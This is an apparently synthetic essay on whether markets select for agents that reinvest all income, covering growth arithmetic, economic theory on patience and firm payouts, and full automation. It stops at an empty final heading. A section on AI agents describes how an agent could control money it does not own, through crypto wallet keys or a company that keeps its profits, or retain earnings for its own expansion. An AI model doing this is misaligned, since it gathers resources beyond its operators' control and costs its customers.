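# Forces that blunt selection for maximal reinvestment

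## The argument that pure reinvestors end up owning everything

Reinvestment means putting income back into assets that earn more income, instead of spending it. Economists have suspected since at least Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving that differences in reinvestment compound. If one household keeps reinvesting even slightly more of its income than another, it eventually owns nearly all the wealth. The argument depends only on growth rates, not on special talent or a wish to dominate, so it applies equally to a family, a firm, a foundation or a computer program with a bank account.

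For most of its history this argument was mainly of theoretical interest, because real fortunes get spent, taxed, divided among heirs and lost in wars, and most people live on wages. Advanced AI has made it a practical question, because capital that needs no human labour could keep earning high returns however much of it accumulates.

### The growth equation

Call an agent's income whatever its assets earn in a year, after making good their wear and loss of value. Consumption is the part of that income it uses up. The reinvestment rate, s, is the fraction it puts back into income-earning assets, and a pure reinvestor is an agent with s = 1, which consumes nothing. The return, r, is income per year per unit of wealth. An agent's wealth then grows at the net rate

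g = s·r − τ − λ

where τ is the share of wealth that wealth taxes take each year and λ is the share lost to accident or to predation (theft, fraud, force or confiscation). The argument in its pure form sets τ and λ to zero, which leaves g = s·r.

Wealth that grows at a constant rate g is W(t) = W(0)·e^(gt). Dividing agent A's wealth by agent B's and taking logarithms gives

ln(W_A/W_B) at time t = ln(W_A/W_B) at the start + (g_A − g_B)·t

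The difference g_A − g_B is the growth gap. As long as it stays positive, the log of the wealth ratio rises in a straight line, and A's wealth share (its wealth divided by total wealth) approaches 100%. Economists use the term "market selection" for this shift of wealth toward whoever's behaviour makes wealth grow fastest, whatever their motives.

Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same return r, but one reinvests everything while the other reinvests 80%. Their growth rates differ by 0.2·r. For the full reinvestor's share of their combined wealth to rise from 50% to 99%, the ratio of their fortunes must rise from 1 to 99, and the natural log of 99 is about 4.6.

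| Return | Growth gap per year | Years until the reinvestor holds 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 point | 460 |
| 30% | 6 points | 77 |
| 100% | 20 points | 23 |

(These times assume continuous compounding. If income arrives once a year, the 23 years become about 44.)

A small starting fortune delays the outcome without changing it. At a 30% return, a reinvestor who begins with 1% of the wealth needs 77 years to reach half, and another 77 to reach 99%. The consumer still gets richer as its share shrinks. If the two start with equal wealth, then by the time the consumer's share has fallen to 1%, its wealth has multiplied about 96 million times and the reinvestor's about 9.5 billion times, whatever the return. The example therefore implicitly assumes an economy with room for a great deal of growth. Less growth is needed if the rival saves less. Against someone who reinvests only 20%, the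 reinvestor reaches 99% after growing about 300-fold.

The table also assumes that the consumer keeps spending a fifth of its income as returns rise. It might instead spend a fixed share of its wealth, say 6% a year, which is a fifth of its income at a 30% return but only 6% at a 100% return. At either return, the gap in growth rates would then be six points and the takeover would take 77 years. Higher returns speed up the takeover only if the consumer responds by spending a larger share of its wealth.

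### What economists have proved

The closest thing to a theorem about pure reinvestors comes from work on financial markets. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, summarise a result they published in 1992. They model traders who buy securities, each of which pays off in only one state of the world. Each trader has one rule for what fraction of wealth to save each period and another for how to divide the savings among the securities. If one trader's rules give the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually controls all the wealth, and prices settle where they would be if nobody else were trading. A trader achieves the highest growth rate by saving at the highest rate in the market and dividing the savings according to the true probabilities of the states.

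The savings rate here is a fraction of wealth, not of income, but the arithmetic is the same. If two traders hold the same portfolio, the ratio of their wealth is multiplied each period by the ratio of their savings rates. If one saves 99% of wealth and the other saves 95%, the first goes from owning half of their combined wealth to owning 99% of it in about 111 periods.

Traders whose rules fit no rational preference can drive out rational traders whose portfolios grow too slowly. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, also give an example in which a trader with mistaken beliefs wins by saving more. One trader correctly expects an asset to double each period. The other wrongly expects it to triple, and therefore saves more. The correct trader's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to under 2% in ten periods. The result depends on the correct trader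 having no way to bet against the optimist's mistake. With a full set of securities, the optimist would lose those bets and be driven out.

A second line of work concerns households that live for ever, or families that behave as if they did, and differ in patience. Robert Becker gave it its standard form in 1980. Imagine families that discount the future at 2%, 4% and 6% a year. While capital is scarce and pays 8%, all of them save, which pushes the return down. Below 6% the least patient family starts to spend its capital, and below 4% the middle one does too. The return settles at 2%, where the most patient family holds all the capital and the others live on wages. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, state the rule for each household: it accumulates wealth if its discount factor multiplied by (one plus the net return) is greater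 than one, and otherwise runs its wealth down. Takashi Hayashi notes that if the interest rate stays constant instead of falling, households split into two classes, one whose wealth shrinks toward zero or subsistence and one whose wealth grows without limit.

Becker's result is weaker than the claim about pure reinvestors in one way. In his final state the capital stock is constant, so the family that owns it consumes all of its net income. That family ends up with all the capital because it is the last to stop saving. A household that never consumed would keep saving past that point, and the outcome would depend on how fast returns diminish.

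Theorists have looked for ways out of this conclusion, partly because real wealth, though unequal, is not all held by one family. In *The Rate of Time Preference and Dynamic Economic Analysis*, Epstein and Hynes (1983) let a household's patience vary with how much it expects to consume. (Andolfatto and Redekop credit them with the model in which the most patient own everything, but that model assumes a constant discount rate, which Epstein and Hynes set out to relax.) In *A Simple Dynamic General Equilibrium Model*, Epstein (1987) showed that if people grow more impatient as they consume more, ownership stays spread out, though more patient people own more.

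That escape fails in a growing economy, at least under the usual assumptions. *Recursive Preferences and Balanced Growth* (Farmer and Lahiri, 2003) studies preferences that allow steady growth, under which scaling up a person's whole consumption path leaves their patience unchanged. With such preferences, either everyone has the same constant discount rate or wealth concentrates completely. Farmer and Lahiri restore a spread of ownership by assuming that people care about their rank and become less patient as they pull ahead of others. Andolfatto and Redekop, however, saw no tendency for people to accumulate less as they grow wealthier. They attribute the spread of wealth to death, which passes a fortune to an heir who may have none of the founder's patience. New arrivals can also spread ownership. In Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*,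 people keep entering the economy with no wealth, and depending on conditions, the most patient own all the capital or share it with others.

Growth also weakens the link between patience and accumulating the most wealth. Blume and Easley show in their 2008 survey that the curvature of a person's preferences matters once the economy expands, since someone who expects to be much richer later may want to enjoy some of that wealth now. In the standard formula, wealth grows at (r − ρ)/γ, where r is the return, ρ is the discount rate and γ measures the dislike of uneven consumption over time. At a 30% return, the wealth of a person with ρ = 5% and γ = 1 grows at 25% a year. A more patient person with ρ = 1% and γ = 2 saves less, so their wealth grows at only 14.5% a year and they fall behind.

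### From a theorem to a forecast

The economist Robin Hanson spent years drawing practical conclusions from this kind of reasoning on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. He advised charitable donors to invest now and give later. He argued that a fund that reinvests its income grows relative to the rest of the world whenever the interest rate exceeds the economy's growth rate. The difference between those two rates is the fund's growth gap against everyone else combined.

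Hanson also offered a reason why so few people act like such a fund. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so natural selection should have led humans to value the next generation's resources at about half their own. Over a 30-year generation, that is a discount rate of roughly 2.3% a year. An institution, or a creature that copies itself whole, need not discount at all. Ageing is a rival explanation for human impatience, though a fund does not age either. The logarithmic version of the theory implies that people spend a fraction of their wealth each year equal to their discount rate. If so, an agent with no such discount that started with the same wealth as a person would hold 99% of their combined wealth after about 200 years.

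### Why wages have held the process back

Pure reinvestors have not come to own everything in two centuries of industrial capitalism, mainly because people also earn wages. If someone with wealth W earns a return r and a yearly wage w, and saves a share s of all income, their wealth grows at s·(r + w/W). The wage term is large for people with modest wealth. For example, a worker with $100,000 in savings, a $50,000 salary and a 5% return who saves a tenth of all income sees their wealth grow by 5.5% a year, compared with 5% for a pure reinvestor with no wage. Without the salary, the worker's wealth would grow by 0.5%.

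Wages also rise as capital accumulates, because labour and capital are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there are too few workers to use them. A saver who adds to the capital stock slightly lowers the return on everyone's capital and slightly raises everyone's pay. If the return falls quickly enough, capital owners as a group earn less after accumulating more, like owners of desert oases who dig so many wells that water becomes cheap.

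Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital substitutes for labour well enough for its owners' share of income to rise as they accumulate more of it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital's share of income in rich countries has historically moved between 20% and 40%, with no long-term rise. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital is a poor substitute for labour.

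They expect full automation to make him right about the future. They define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work, but production would no longer need them. The limiting case is an AK economy, in which output is a constant A times the capital stock K. Doubling capital doubles output, so the return on capital does not fall as it accumulates. Wages shrink as a share of income, so the wage term that let the worker keep up becomes negligible, leaving g = s·r, with r high and steady.

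Trammell and Patel distinguish a one-time jump in inequality from a continuing rise. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, is about 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75. Company shares, which stand to gain most from automation, are even more concentrated than wealth as a whole, and Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini for income might settle near 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national Gini for income on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

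They argue that it would not settle there, because people differ in their saving rate, s, and their return on investment, r. The rich have historically saved more of their income. They also have access to better investments, since large investors can afford expert advice and buy into private firms before the public can. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of the essay.

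On this account, the people who end up owning everything are those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk for long-run growth (roughly the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets), and can best bind themselves and their heirs to keep reinvesting. Saving more raises s, and commitment keeps s high when a fortune changes hands. In the basic equation, starting wealth affects only how soon the fastest-growing fortune takes over. But if bigger fortunes earn higher returns, starting wealth also raises r, and a latecomer who reinvests everything may never catch up.

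### Objections to the premises

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way, but regards a labour share of zero as a special case that requires either machines that are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital that grows for ever. Capital grows for ever only if the return on the next machine always covers depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. He takes 30% a year as a plausible loss of value for cutting-edge AI hardware, mostly from obsolescence, and 3% as the return savers demand. The next machine would then have to earn more than 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income and workers the rest.

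This is a good reply to the claim that labour income vanishes, but a weaker reply to the claim about who owns the capital. Once accumulation stops, Becker's result can still apply, and the most patient families can end up owning all the capital. The 3% is also a typical saver's rate of impatience, whereas a pure reinvestor demands nothing for waiting and keeps buying machines as long as they earn anything above depreciation. So Albrecht's argument limits how much of the economy's income reinvestors can collect, but has little effect on their share of wealth.

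In *Dos Capital*, a response from January 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes different premises, which Trammell and Patel leave unstated: that humanity survives and thrives, that humans go on owning most of the capital and making sensible decisions about it in a world of far more capable minds, and that everyone respects private property forever and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. He agrees that the conclusion follows from these premises ("This is basic math"), but he does not accept them. He expects that if AI systems may own property, those that aim for the highest returns will end up with everything, and he doubts that the property system would keep working if they may not. He also notes that groups with much wealth and little power have often had their wealth taken from them.

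Of his two main doubts, insecure property is the more serious threat to the accumulator, because it makes λ positive, and a large fortune with weak defenders may face a higher λ than a small one. Ownership by AI systems would change who wins, but selection would still favor maximal reinvestment. It might even strengthen that selection, since software doesn't need food, housing or retirement and could come closer to s = 1 than any family.

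### Four ways to interfere with a growth gap

Whether a force of this kind protects the consumer depends on which of four effects it has on the growth gap. The pair from the earlier example can illustrate them. Both earn 30%, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests 80%.

Some forces slow both agents' growth without changing the gap between their growth rates. A wealth tax of 3% a year on both agents lowers each growth rate by three points, and the reinvestor still holds 99% of their combined wealth after 77 years. Others narrow the gap. If the return falls to 15%, the gap halves to three points and the reinvestor takes 153 years to reach 99%.

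A force can reverse the gap only if it slows the reinvestor's growth more than the consumer's. If thieves or governments take 8% of the reinvestor's wealth every year and nothing from the consumer, the reinvestor grows at 22% and the consumer at 24%. The reinvestor's share of their combined wealth then falls from half to 1% in about 230 years.

The remaining possibility is that a war, a confiscation or a spendthrift heir periodically resets the reinvestor's fortune, while the gap in growth rates stays the same between resets. With a gap of six percentage points a year, the reinvestor's fortune grows about twentyfold relative to the consumer's in 50 years, so losing 95% of it once every 50 years is enough to keep the two level indefinitely.

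## What must be true before markets can select for reinvestment

A gap between two agents' growth rates changes who owns what only if several other things are true. Market selection for reinvestment needs all of the following:

1. Agents differ in how much of their income they reinvest.
2. The differences last.
3. An agent's growth depends on its own retained earnings, meaning the profit it keeps instead of paying out.
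4. The agent gets to keep what it earns.
5. Enough time passes before something resets its wealth.

The basic growth equation assumes all five conditions. Real firms meet most of them only in part, and today's AI agents mostly do not keep what they earn.

### Firms that grow out of their own profits

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets keep whichever firms make a profit, whether through skill or luck. In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that the surviving firms would behave as if they were maximising profit. Alchian's version fits reinvestment better, because selection can only work on behaviour that some firm already shows. Alchian compared the market to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley's 2007 survey). If every firm in an industry pays out at least 40% of its profit, selection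 can at most produce an industry of firms that retain 60%.

*Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter 1964) and *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter 1982) study how selection works when firms fund their growth from retained earnings. The most profitable firms have the most to reinvest, so they grow fastest and come to dominate. Blume and Easley point out that the 1982 model holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always the best. The argument also depends on firms retaining similar shares of their profit. A firm that earns 12% and retains 70% of it grows at 8.4%, more slowly than a firm that earns 10% and retains everything.

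*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models a market in which prices respond to what firms produce and owners decide how much to reinvest. Each firm has one owner, who can neither borrow nor invest elsewhere. Production takes one period, and the firm must buy its inputs with money the owner has left in it. Each owner's figure for a period is their discount factor (the weight they give to next period relative to this one) multiplied by the return on the last dollar invested. If the product of one owner's figures over time grows without limit relative to another's, the other owner's share of all capital shrinks to zero.

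In the simplest version, owners reinvest a fixed fraction of revenue equal to their discount factor. Suppose one owner reinvests 98% of revenue in a firm that turns each dollar into $1.05, and another reinvests 95% in a better firm that turns each dollar into $1.07. The first owner's capital grows by 2.9% per period and the second's by about 1.7%, so the worse firm drives out the better one as long as those returns hold.

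Some owners who save little are safe from this selection. If a firm is the only producer of something people cannot do without, the product's price and the firm's return both rise without limit as output shrinks. Blume and Easley use this argument for two equally patient owners who run their firms badly or well. The same reasoning should protect an owner who simply saves less.

Selection among real firms is much weaker than these models suggest. Economists who follow firms over time have mostly found that productivity and profitability only weakly predict which firms grow. One likely reason is that profitable firms can pay their profits to shareholders or hold them as cash instead of reinvesting them, while firms with no profit can expand by borrowing.

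### Payouts and bankruptcy

Retention also affects whether a firm survives. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model a firm whose capital rises with its earnings and falls with its payouts. Earnings are random with a positive mean, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Its manager tries to maximise the expected total of future payouts, discounted at the market interest rate.

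The manager has to decide whether each dollar is worth more inside the firm or outside it. When the firm is close to bankruptcy, a dollar left inside is worth more than a dollar to the owners, because it may save the firm. As capital builds up, another dollar adds less safety and, with decreasing returns, little to earnings. At some finite level of capital, b*, a dollar is worth the same inside and outside. The best policy is to pay out nothing while capital is below b* and to pay out any capital in excess of b*.

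The manager also changes how much risk to take. Near bankruptcy, the manager chooses projects with the highest ratio of mean earnings to variance, but at b* chooses those with the highest mean earnings, however risky they are.

Under this policy, capital never rises above b*. Each time the firm reaches b*, there is some chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it returns to b*. That chance may be small, but the firm faces it repeatedly, so it eventually fails with probability 1, and the expected time to failure is finite.

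A firm that pays out less than its mean earnings behaves differently. Its capital tends to drift upward, and the longer it lasts, the further it gets from bankruptcy. Suppose it starts with capital y, earns m a year on average with variance σ², and pays out a constant w a year. If w is less than m, the probability that it never fails is

1 − exp(−2·(m − w)·y/σ²)

If w is equal to m or greater, the probability is zero.

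For example, suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. Its retained cash earns nothing, and the interest rate is 5%. Under Dutta and Radner's formulas, b* is about $8.4 million, and a firm that starts with that much capital and maximises discounted payouts lasts about 121 years on average. The table gives the prospects of firms that start with the same capital but pay out a constant amount.

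| Payout per year | Chance of surviving forever |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 98.5% |
| $500,000 | 88% |
| $900,000 | 34% |
| $1 million | 0% |

Paying out nothing gives the best chance of survival, but a partial cut provides most of the benefit. Reducing the payout from $900,000 to $500,000 raises the chance of survival by 54 percentage points, and eliminating the remaining $500,000 adds another 11.

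A firm that never pays out also has trouble finding investors, because a stake in it is worthless to them. Dutta and Radner show that a firm can offer investors the market return and still hold money back, provided it is more productive than the least productive firm that gets funding. In their example, the entrepreneur pays investors what the market requires, takes no personal payout and leaves the surplus in the firm. Once an otherwise identical firm that maximised payouts would have gone bankrupt, the entrepreneur's firm switches to a constant payout below its mean earnings and has a positive chance of lasting forever.

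Takeovers set another limit. If a firm accumulates more capital than its shareholders want, a buyer can take control and pay out the excess. Managers can hoard more when takeovers are harder. A self-funded firm with a single owner faces neither limit, so the case for some payout is strongest for firms that rely on other people's money.

Suppose new firms of both kinds keep entering the market. The ones that survive forever accumulate, while the number of payout maximisers levels off on average, so payout maximisers eventually become a negligible fraction of firms. Refinancing does not necessarily save them, because if each rescue costs more than the last, selling off the assets can eventually make more sense.

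These results are about the number of firms of each type, and the most numerous type need not hold the most wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a related model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that prioritise survival come to dominate the population, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

The results also rely on decreasing returns. In the model, an extra dollar of capital must add less to expected yearly earnings than it would earn at the market interest rate. That assumption fails in an AK economy, where returns do not fall as capital accumulates, if the return is above the interest rate. Retaining a dollar would then always allow a larger payout later, even after discounting, so the payout maximiser would have no reason to start paying out and would act just like a pure reinvestor. Dutta and Radner's model therefore distinguishes the two types most clearly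 in the kind of economy where maximal reinvestment is least rewarding.

Dutta and Radner trace part of their disagreement with Nelson and Winter to the meaning of "profit". Nelson and Winter use the word for what a firm earns, while Dutta and Radner use it for what the owners receive. A firm can do very well by Nelson and Winter's definition by never paying its owners.

### Prices that never settle

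Even when firms can grow only out of retained earnings, the market may never select a winner. Blume and Easley give an example with two goods that people use together, such as printers and ink. One firm makes mostly printers and the other mostly ink, and both owners reinvest the same fraction of their revenue. If the printer firm has too much capital, it makes too many printers. Their price collapses, and the firm loses money and has less to invest in the next period. The ink firm then has too much capital, and the same thing happens to it.

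These swings die out if people can easily substitute one good for the other, but never do if the goods are strong enough complements. In this example, the threshold is an elasticity of substitution of about 0.4, meaning a 1% change in relative prices changes the mix people buy by only 0.4%. As the elasticity falls below that, the firms' capital first alternates between two levels, then cycles among four, and eventually moves chaotically.

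A second example has four firms. Two are specialists that together can produce both goods more efficiently than anyone else. The other two make a mixture of both and waste some of the input. When the goods are very strong complements, both specialists disappear and only the inefficient firms remain. A specialist that then enters the market loses its money even if it starts with a third of all the capital. Specialists probably fail because their returns vary more from period to period, and large swings lower their compound growth rate. A merger would save them, because the combined firm could divide its capital correctly between the two goods.

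Selection for reinvestment continues between owners of the same kind of firm despite these price swings. These owners earn the same return in every period, so whoever reinvests more pulls ahead. The swings can protect a low saver only if it owns different assets. If its assets earn a compound 6% a year and a pure reinvestor's earn 4%, it can spend a third of its income and still keep pace.

### Outside money

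A company that pays out all its profit can still expand by borrowing or selling new shares. In that case, retaining profit gives a firm little advantage over its rivals.

Blume and Easley add a market for capital to their model. If every investor has perfect foresight, nobody funds inferior firms, so the market has none to select against. If some investors are mistaken, whether an inferior firm survives depends on what happens to the investors who back it.

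In one example, a mistaken investor always puts 87.5% of their savings into one technology and the rest into another that is plainly inferior. A second investor saves at the same rate but holds forecasts that would be right if everyone shared them. The mistaken investor's share of wealth shrinks to nothing only if the second investor starts with more than about 99.94% of the total. From most other starting points, the mistaken investor's share ends up fluctuating between about 29% and 62%. The firm using the inferior technology survives throughout on new outside money.

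But outside money moves selection for reinvestment from firms to their owners rather than ending it. Suppose someone holds shares in companies that pay out all their profit, and uses every dividend to buy more shares. That person reinvests everything, even though the companies reinvest nothing. The final owner's reinvestment rate is the one that matters for who ends up with the world's wealth, so evidence that firms with high payouts do well counts only weakly against the argument.

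### Centuries of selection for patience

Selection among families can be slow even when differences persist. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2020) suggests that real interest rates fell from around 12% in the fourteenth century to just over 1% today because patient people had more children, making societies more patient. This explanation requires that people differ in patience, that children take after their parents, and that patient people have larger families. There is experimental and survey evidence for the first two. For the third, the paper uses a German household survey in which people who rate themselves as more patient have more children, even after controlling for age, income and other characteristics.

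In their model, each family line has its own discount factor for a 25-year generation, and children inherit it exactly. Parents divide their income between consumption, children and land, the only capital. Each generation, the ratio of two lines' populations is multiplied by the ratio of their discount factors. If one line discounts the future at 3% a year and another at 4%, the more patient line takes about 460 years to grow from half of their combined population to 99%.

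Stefanski and Trew fit the model to world population in 1300 and 2000 and to modern measurements of patience. In 1300 the least patient group makes up about 90% of the population. By 1600 the next group makes up more than 90%, and over the following 400 years a third group overtakes it. The most patient lines still need thousands of years to take over completely.

Patient lines could take over much faster with a head start. In one simulation, 1% of the median line suddenly becomes as patient as the most patient line in the model. These people buy up the land, everyone else goes into debt, and the takeover is complete in less than a thousand years. A change toward impatience has almost no effect, because the impatient group soon shrinks.

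A single reset of wealth does little to stop the process. In another simulation, a revolution in 2025 divides all the land equally. Wealth inequality falls to zero, but one generation later it is slightly higher than it would have been without the revolution, because the patient families have bought the land back. The supply of land in the model never grows, so selection can greatly increase patience even when total capital does not grow.

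The model's match with historical interest rates is less impressive than it first appears, because Stefanski and Trew set its return for the year 2000 at 6.3%, based on shares, far above the about 1% in the interest rate series they want to explain. The model also assumes that children inherit their parents' patience exactly, and a weaker link would presumably slow selection down. Institutions and computer programs don't have to wait for a new generation, so the model's timescale of centuries is a guide only to selection through births.

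### Copying the biggest spenders

People also learn how much to save from those around them, and this can work against reinvestment. *Emergent inequality and endogenous dynamics in a simple behavioral macroeconomic model* (Asano, Kolb and colleagues, 2019) simulates households that earn the same wage plus a return on their own capital. At random intervals, each household copies the saving rate of whichever neighbour is consuming the most, with a small random error.

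When households do this often, saving falls almost to zero and the economy stays poor. The quickest way to become the neighbourhood's biggest spender is to stop saving, and others copy the spender before the money runs out. When households update rarely, those that have saved for a long time have become rich enough to spend the most, so their neighbours copy them instead. For the range in which households all behave much alike, Asano and colleagues derive an approximate saving rate:

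s = (1 − e^(−δT/2)) / (2 − e^(−δT/2))

Here δ is the rate at which capital wears out and T is the average time between updates. If capital wears out at 5% a year, households that update every 10 years save about 18% of their income, and those that update every 50 years save about 42%.

Once households update their saving rates rarely enough, the population splits into a rich group that saves around 90% of its income and a poor group that saves around 5%. Households do not stay rich permanently. When capital is plentiful, returns are low, and a rich household that copies a low saver starts spending heavily, which its neighbours notice and imitate. Many of them end up poor. Capital then becomes scarce, returns rise, and people start to copy the savers again. Over the whole cycle, total saving averages close to 50% of income, the rate that gives the highest steady consumption in this economy.

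Nobody in this model would copy a pure reinvestor, because a pure reinvestor consumes nothing. But that protects low savers only if every household copies others. A household that ignored its neighbours and saved all of its income would still accumulate capital while its neighbours' capital rose and fell. It is uncertain how closely real households resemble those in the model, though *Capital Inequality Induced Business Cycles* (2023), which uses similar assumptions, discusses evidence that anxiety about status leads people to spend more when others do.

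### AI agents that do not own their earnings

AI agents are software systems that can carry out tasks such as trading, buying services or running an online shop. They are generally not legal persons and cannot own property, so what they earn belongs to the people or companies that run them. If an operator collects all the profit, the agent's own reinvestment rate is zero, whatever it would have done with the money.

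Owners who withdraw the profits their AI agents earn prevent selection among the agents, but they don't change selection among owners. The growth equation then applies to the owners. A family that spends part of what its agents earn will still accumulate wealth more slowly than one that spends nothing.

An AI agent might get around this by controlling money that it does not legally own. It could hold the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet or manage a company whose shareholders leave all the profits in the business. A company is the more durable option because it can own property and sign contracts, but its shareholders can usually end the arrangement by replacing the manager or demanding a payout.

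The number of copies of an AI agent also depends very little on its retained earnings. Developers decide which models to build, and customers decide which ones to pay for. This favours models that are useful to both. If an agent kept part of its earnings to fund its own expansion, that would cost the customer money, and a customer who noticed would probably switch to another agent. Some customers might want an agent that is exceptionally good at accumulating wealth, but they would want the wealth for themselves.

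Many agents run on the same few models, which probably makes them more alike than human managers are. This similarity reduces variation in reinvestment only if operators leave the decision to the model. Two copies of the same model will reinvest at very different rates if one operator tells its copy to distribute profits and another tells its copy to keep them. If operators give no instructions, a shared tendency to save would raise every agent's growth rate without making some grow faster than others.

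Software can preserve a reinvestment rule much better than a family can. Exact copying and error-correcting codes could keep the rule unchanged for centuries. In practice, though, operators rewrite their instructions and replace old models with new ones. A fortune held by a company could survive those changes, provided somebody gives each new model the same rule.

Easy copying could also make it harder for AI-run firms to retain money. In Dutta and Radner's model, firms can hold back some of their profit because they have an advantage that competitors cannot copy immediately. If anyone could copy the best firm instantly and without limit, investors would fund only firms that paid out as much as possible. An AI-run firm that needed their money would have to do the same, while one that financed itself could keep retaining everything.

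### Reinvesting now to consume later

Suppose one agent never wants to consume anything and another wants to consume a great deal, but not for 200 years. Both reinvest all their income until then, so they grow at the same rate. Selection acts on what agents do with their income, not on their reasons, so the market cannot favour either of them during that time.

A thought experiment about space colonisation shows how little having plans for later might slow a civilisation's expansion. Two civilisations start spreading through empty space at the same time. One cares only about spreading, while the other wants to use the stars it reaches to support happy lives, so its probes have to carry some extra instructions. These might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. By the time the first civilisation has travelled 10 billion light-years, the second would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

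Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a limited distance are reachable, so the competition for territory ends long before such a small handicap matters. The second civilisation can then pursue its original goals. If there were always more territory to claim, even this handicap would eventually decide the outcome.

The strategy works less well for wealth that can keep growing indefinitely. Once the second agent starts to consume, its share of their combined wealth begins to shrink. It may not mind if it cares about how much it consumes and not about its share.

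Waiting also requires a lot of self-control, and the plan must last as long as the wait. If an agent spreads by copying itself, some copies might lose the instruction to stop accumulating and keep growing after the others stopped. Software can guard against such errors much better than genes can. A harder problem is that an agent that stops growing must still be able to defend what it has against rivals that don't stop.

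## Diminishing returns and fixed resources

Diminishing returns can affect a whole economy or a single owner. An economy may accumulate so much capital that each new machine adds less than the last, which lowers everyone's rate of return and slows everyone's growth. Whether this also keeps consumers from losing ground to reinvestors depends on how the consumers decide what to spend. A single owner may also grow so large that it earns a lower rate of return than its smaller rivals, whose returns don't change. This slows only large owners, who will often be the reinvestors.

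### When everyone's return falls

Suppose all agents earn the same return, r, and each consumes a fixed fraction of its income. The growth gap at any moment is the difference in reinvestment rates multiplied by r, so over any period

change in ln(W_A/W_B) = (s_A − s_B) × (sum of r over the period)

If the sum of all future returns is finite, the reinvestor's lead is limited. Suppose the annual return starts at 30% and decays at 5% a year, halving about every 14 years. The returns then sum to 0.30/0.05 = 6. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests 80% and consumes the rest. The log of their wealth ratio rises by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the ratio levels off near 3.3 and the full reinvestor's share of their combined wealth levels off near 77%. The full reinvestor's wealth grows about 400-fold in total and the other agent's about 120-fold.

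The ceiling depends on returns falling quickly all the way to zero. If the return starts the same way but levels off at 2%, the reinvestor reaches 99% after about 870 years. If it follows 0.30/(1 + 0.05·t), which also falls 5% a year at first but then more and more slowly, the reinvestor reaches 99% after about 900 years.

There is no ceiling if the consumer spends a fixed fraction of its wealth. If it spends 6% a year, like the earlier consumer, its growth rate stays six points below the reinvestor's even as the return decays, so the reinvestor still holds 99% of their combined wealth after 77 years. The consumer's fortune peaks after 32 years at about 18 times its starting value, then shrinks because the return has dropped below 6%.

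Real savers probably fall somewhere between these two rules. The evidence comes from an argument about Thomas Piketty's "second fundamental law of capitalism", which holds that the ratio of wealth to income tends toward the saving rate divided by the growth rate. If people keep saving the same share of income as growth slows toward zero, the ratio rises without limit. In *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?* (2014), Krusell and Smith object that people would not keep saving that share. Piketty measures saving after depreciation, and holding that rate constant as growth stops would eventually require an economy to save its entire output.

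In the textbook model, people save a constant share of output before depreciation, and the net saving rate, which is measured after depreciation, falls as growth slows. If they save 26% of output and capital wears out at 5% a year, Krusell and Smith's formula gives a net saving rate of about 12% when growth is 3%, 5.5% when growth is 1%, and zero when growth is zero. US data since the Second World War fit this pattern better than Piketty's assumption, and by 2014 US net saving was already close to zero.

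If growth slows because returns fall, ordinary savers may save a smaller share of their income, while a pure reinvestor keeps saving all of it. The gap in their saving rates, s, then widens even as the return, r, shrinks. In the decaying-return example, a rival that consumed all its income from the start would end up with 1/400 of the reinvestor's wealth instead of about a third.

### Why Becker's families do not stay level

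*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) models families that differ in patience. One group ends up with all the capital despite diminishing returns, because returns stop falling before they reach zero.

A family keeps a constant, positive amount of wealth only if the interest rate equals its discount rate. There is only one interest rate, so families with different discount rates cannot all keep a constant, positive amount of wealth at the same time (Suen 2012, *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*).

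In the earlier example, the return settles at 2%, the discount rate of the most patient family. If capital became so plentiful that the return fell to 1%, even that family would start consuming its capital, and the return would rise again.

Mitra and Sorger, in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove a strong version of this result for a one-sector economy in which households cannot borrow. The economy approaches its only steady state from any starting point, and the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. The other households run their holdings down to exactly zero, which they can do because they can live on their wages.

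A pure reinvestor lowers the long-run return on capital because it keeps buying machines at any return above zero. Even the family that requires a 2% return eventually sells. In an economy with only labour and machines, and no technical progress, accumulation ends when another machine earns just enough to cover its own depreciation. The pure reinvestor then owns all the capital but earns no net income from it, and all net income goes to workers. Diminishing returns can therefore eliminate the reinvestor's income without reducing its share of wealth.

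### Ways for others to keep some capital

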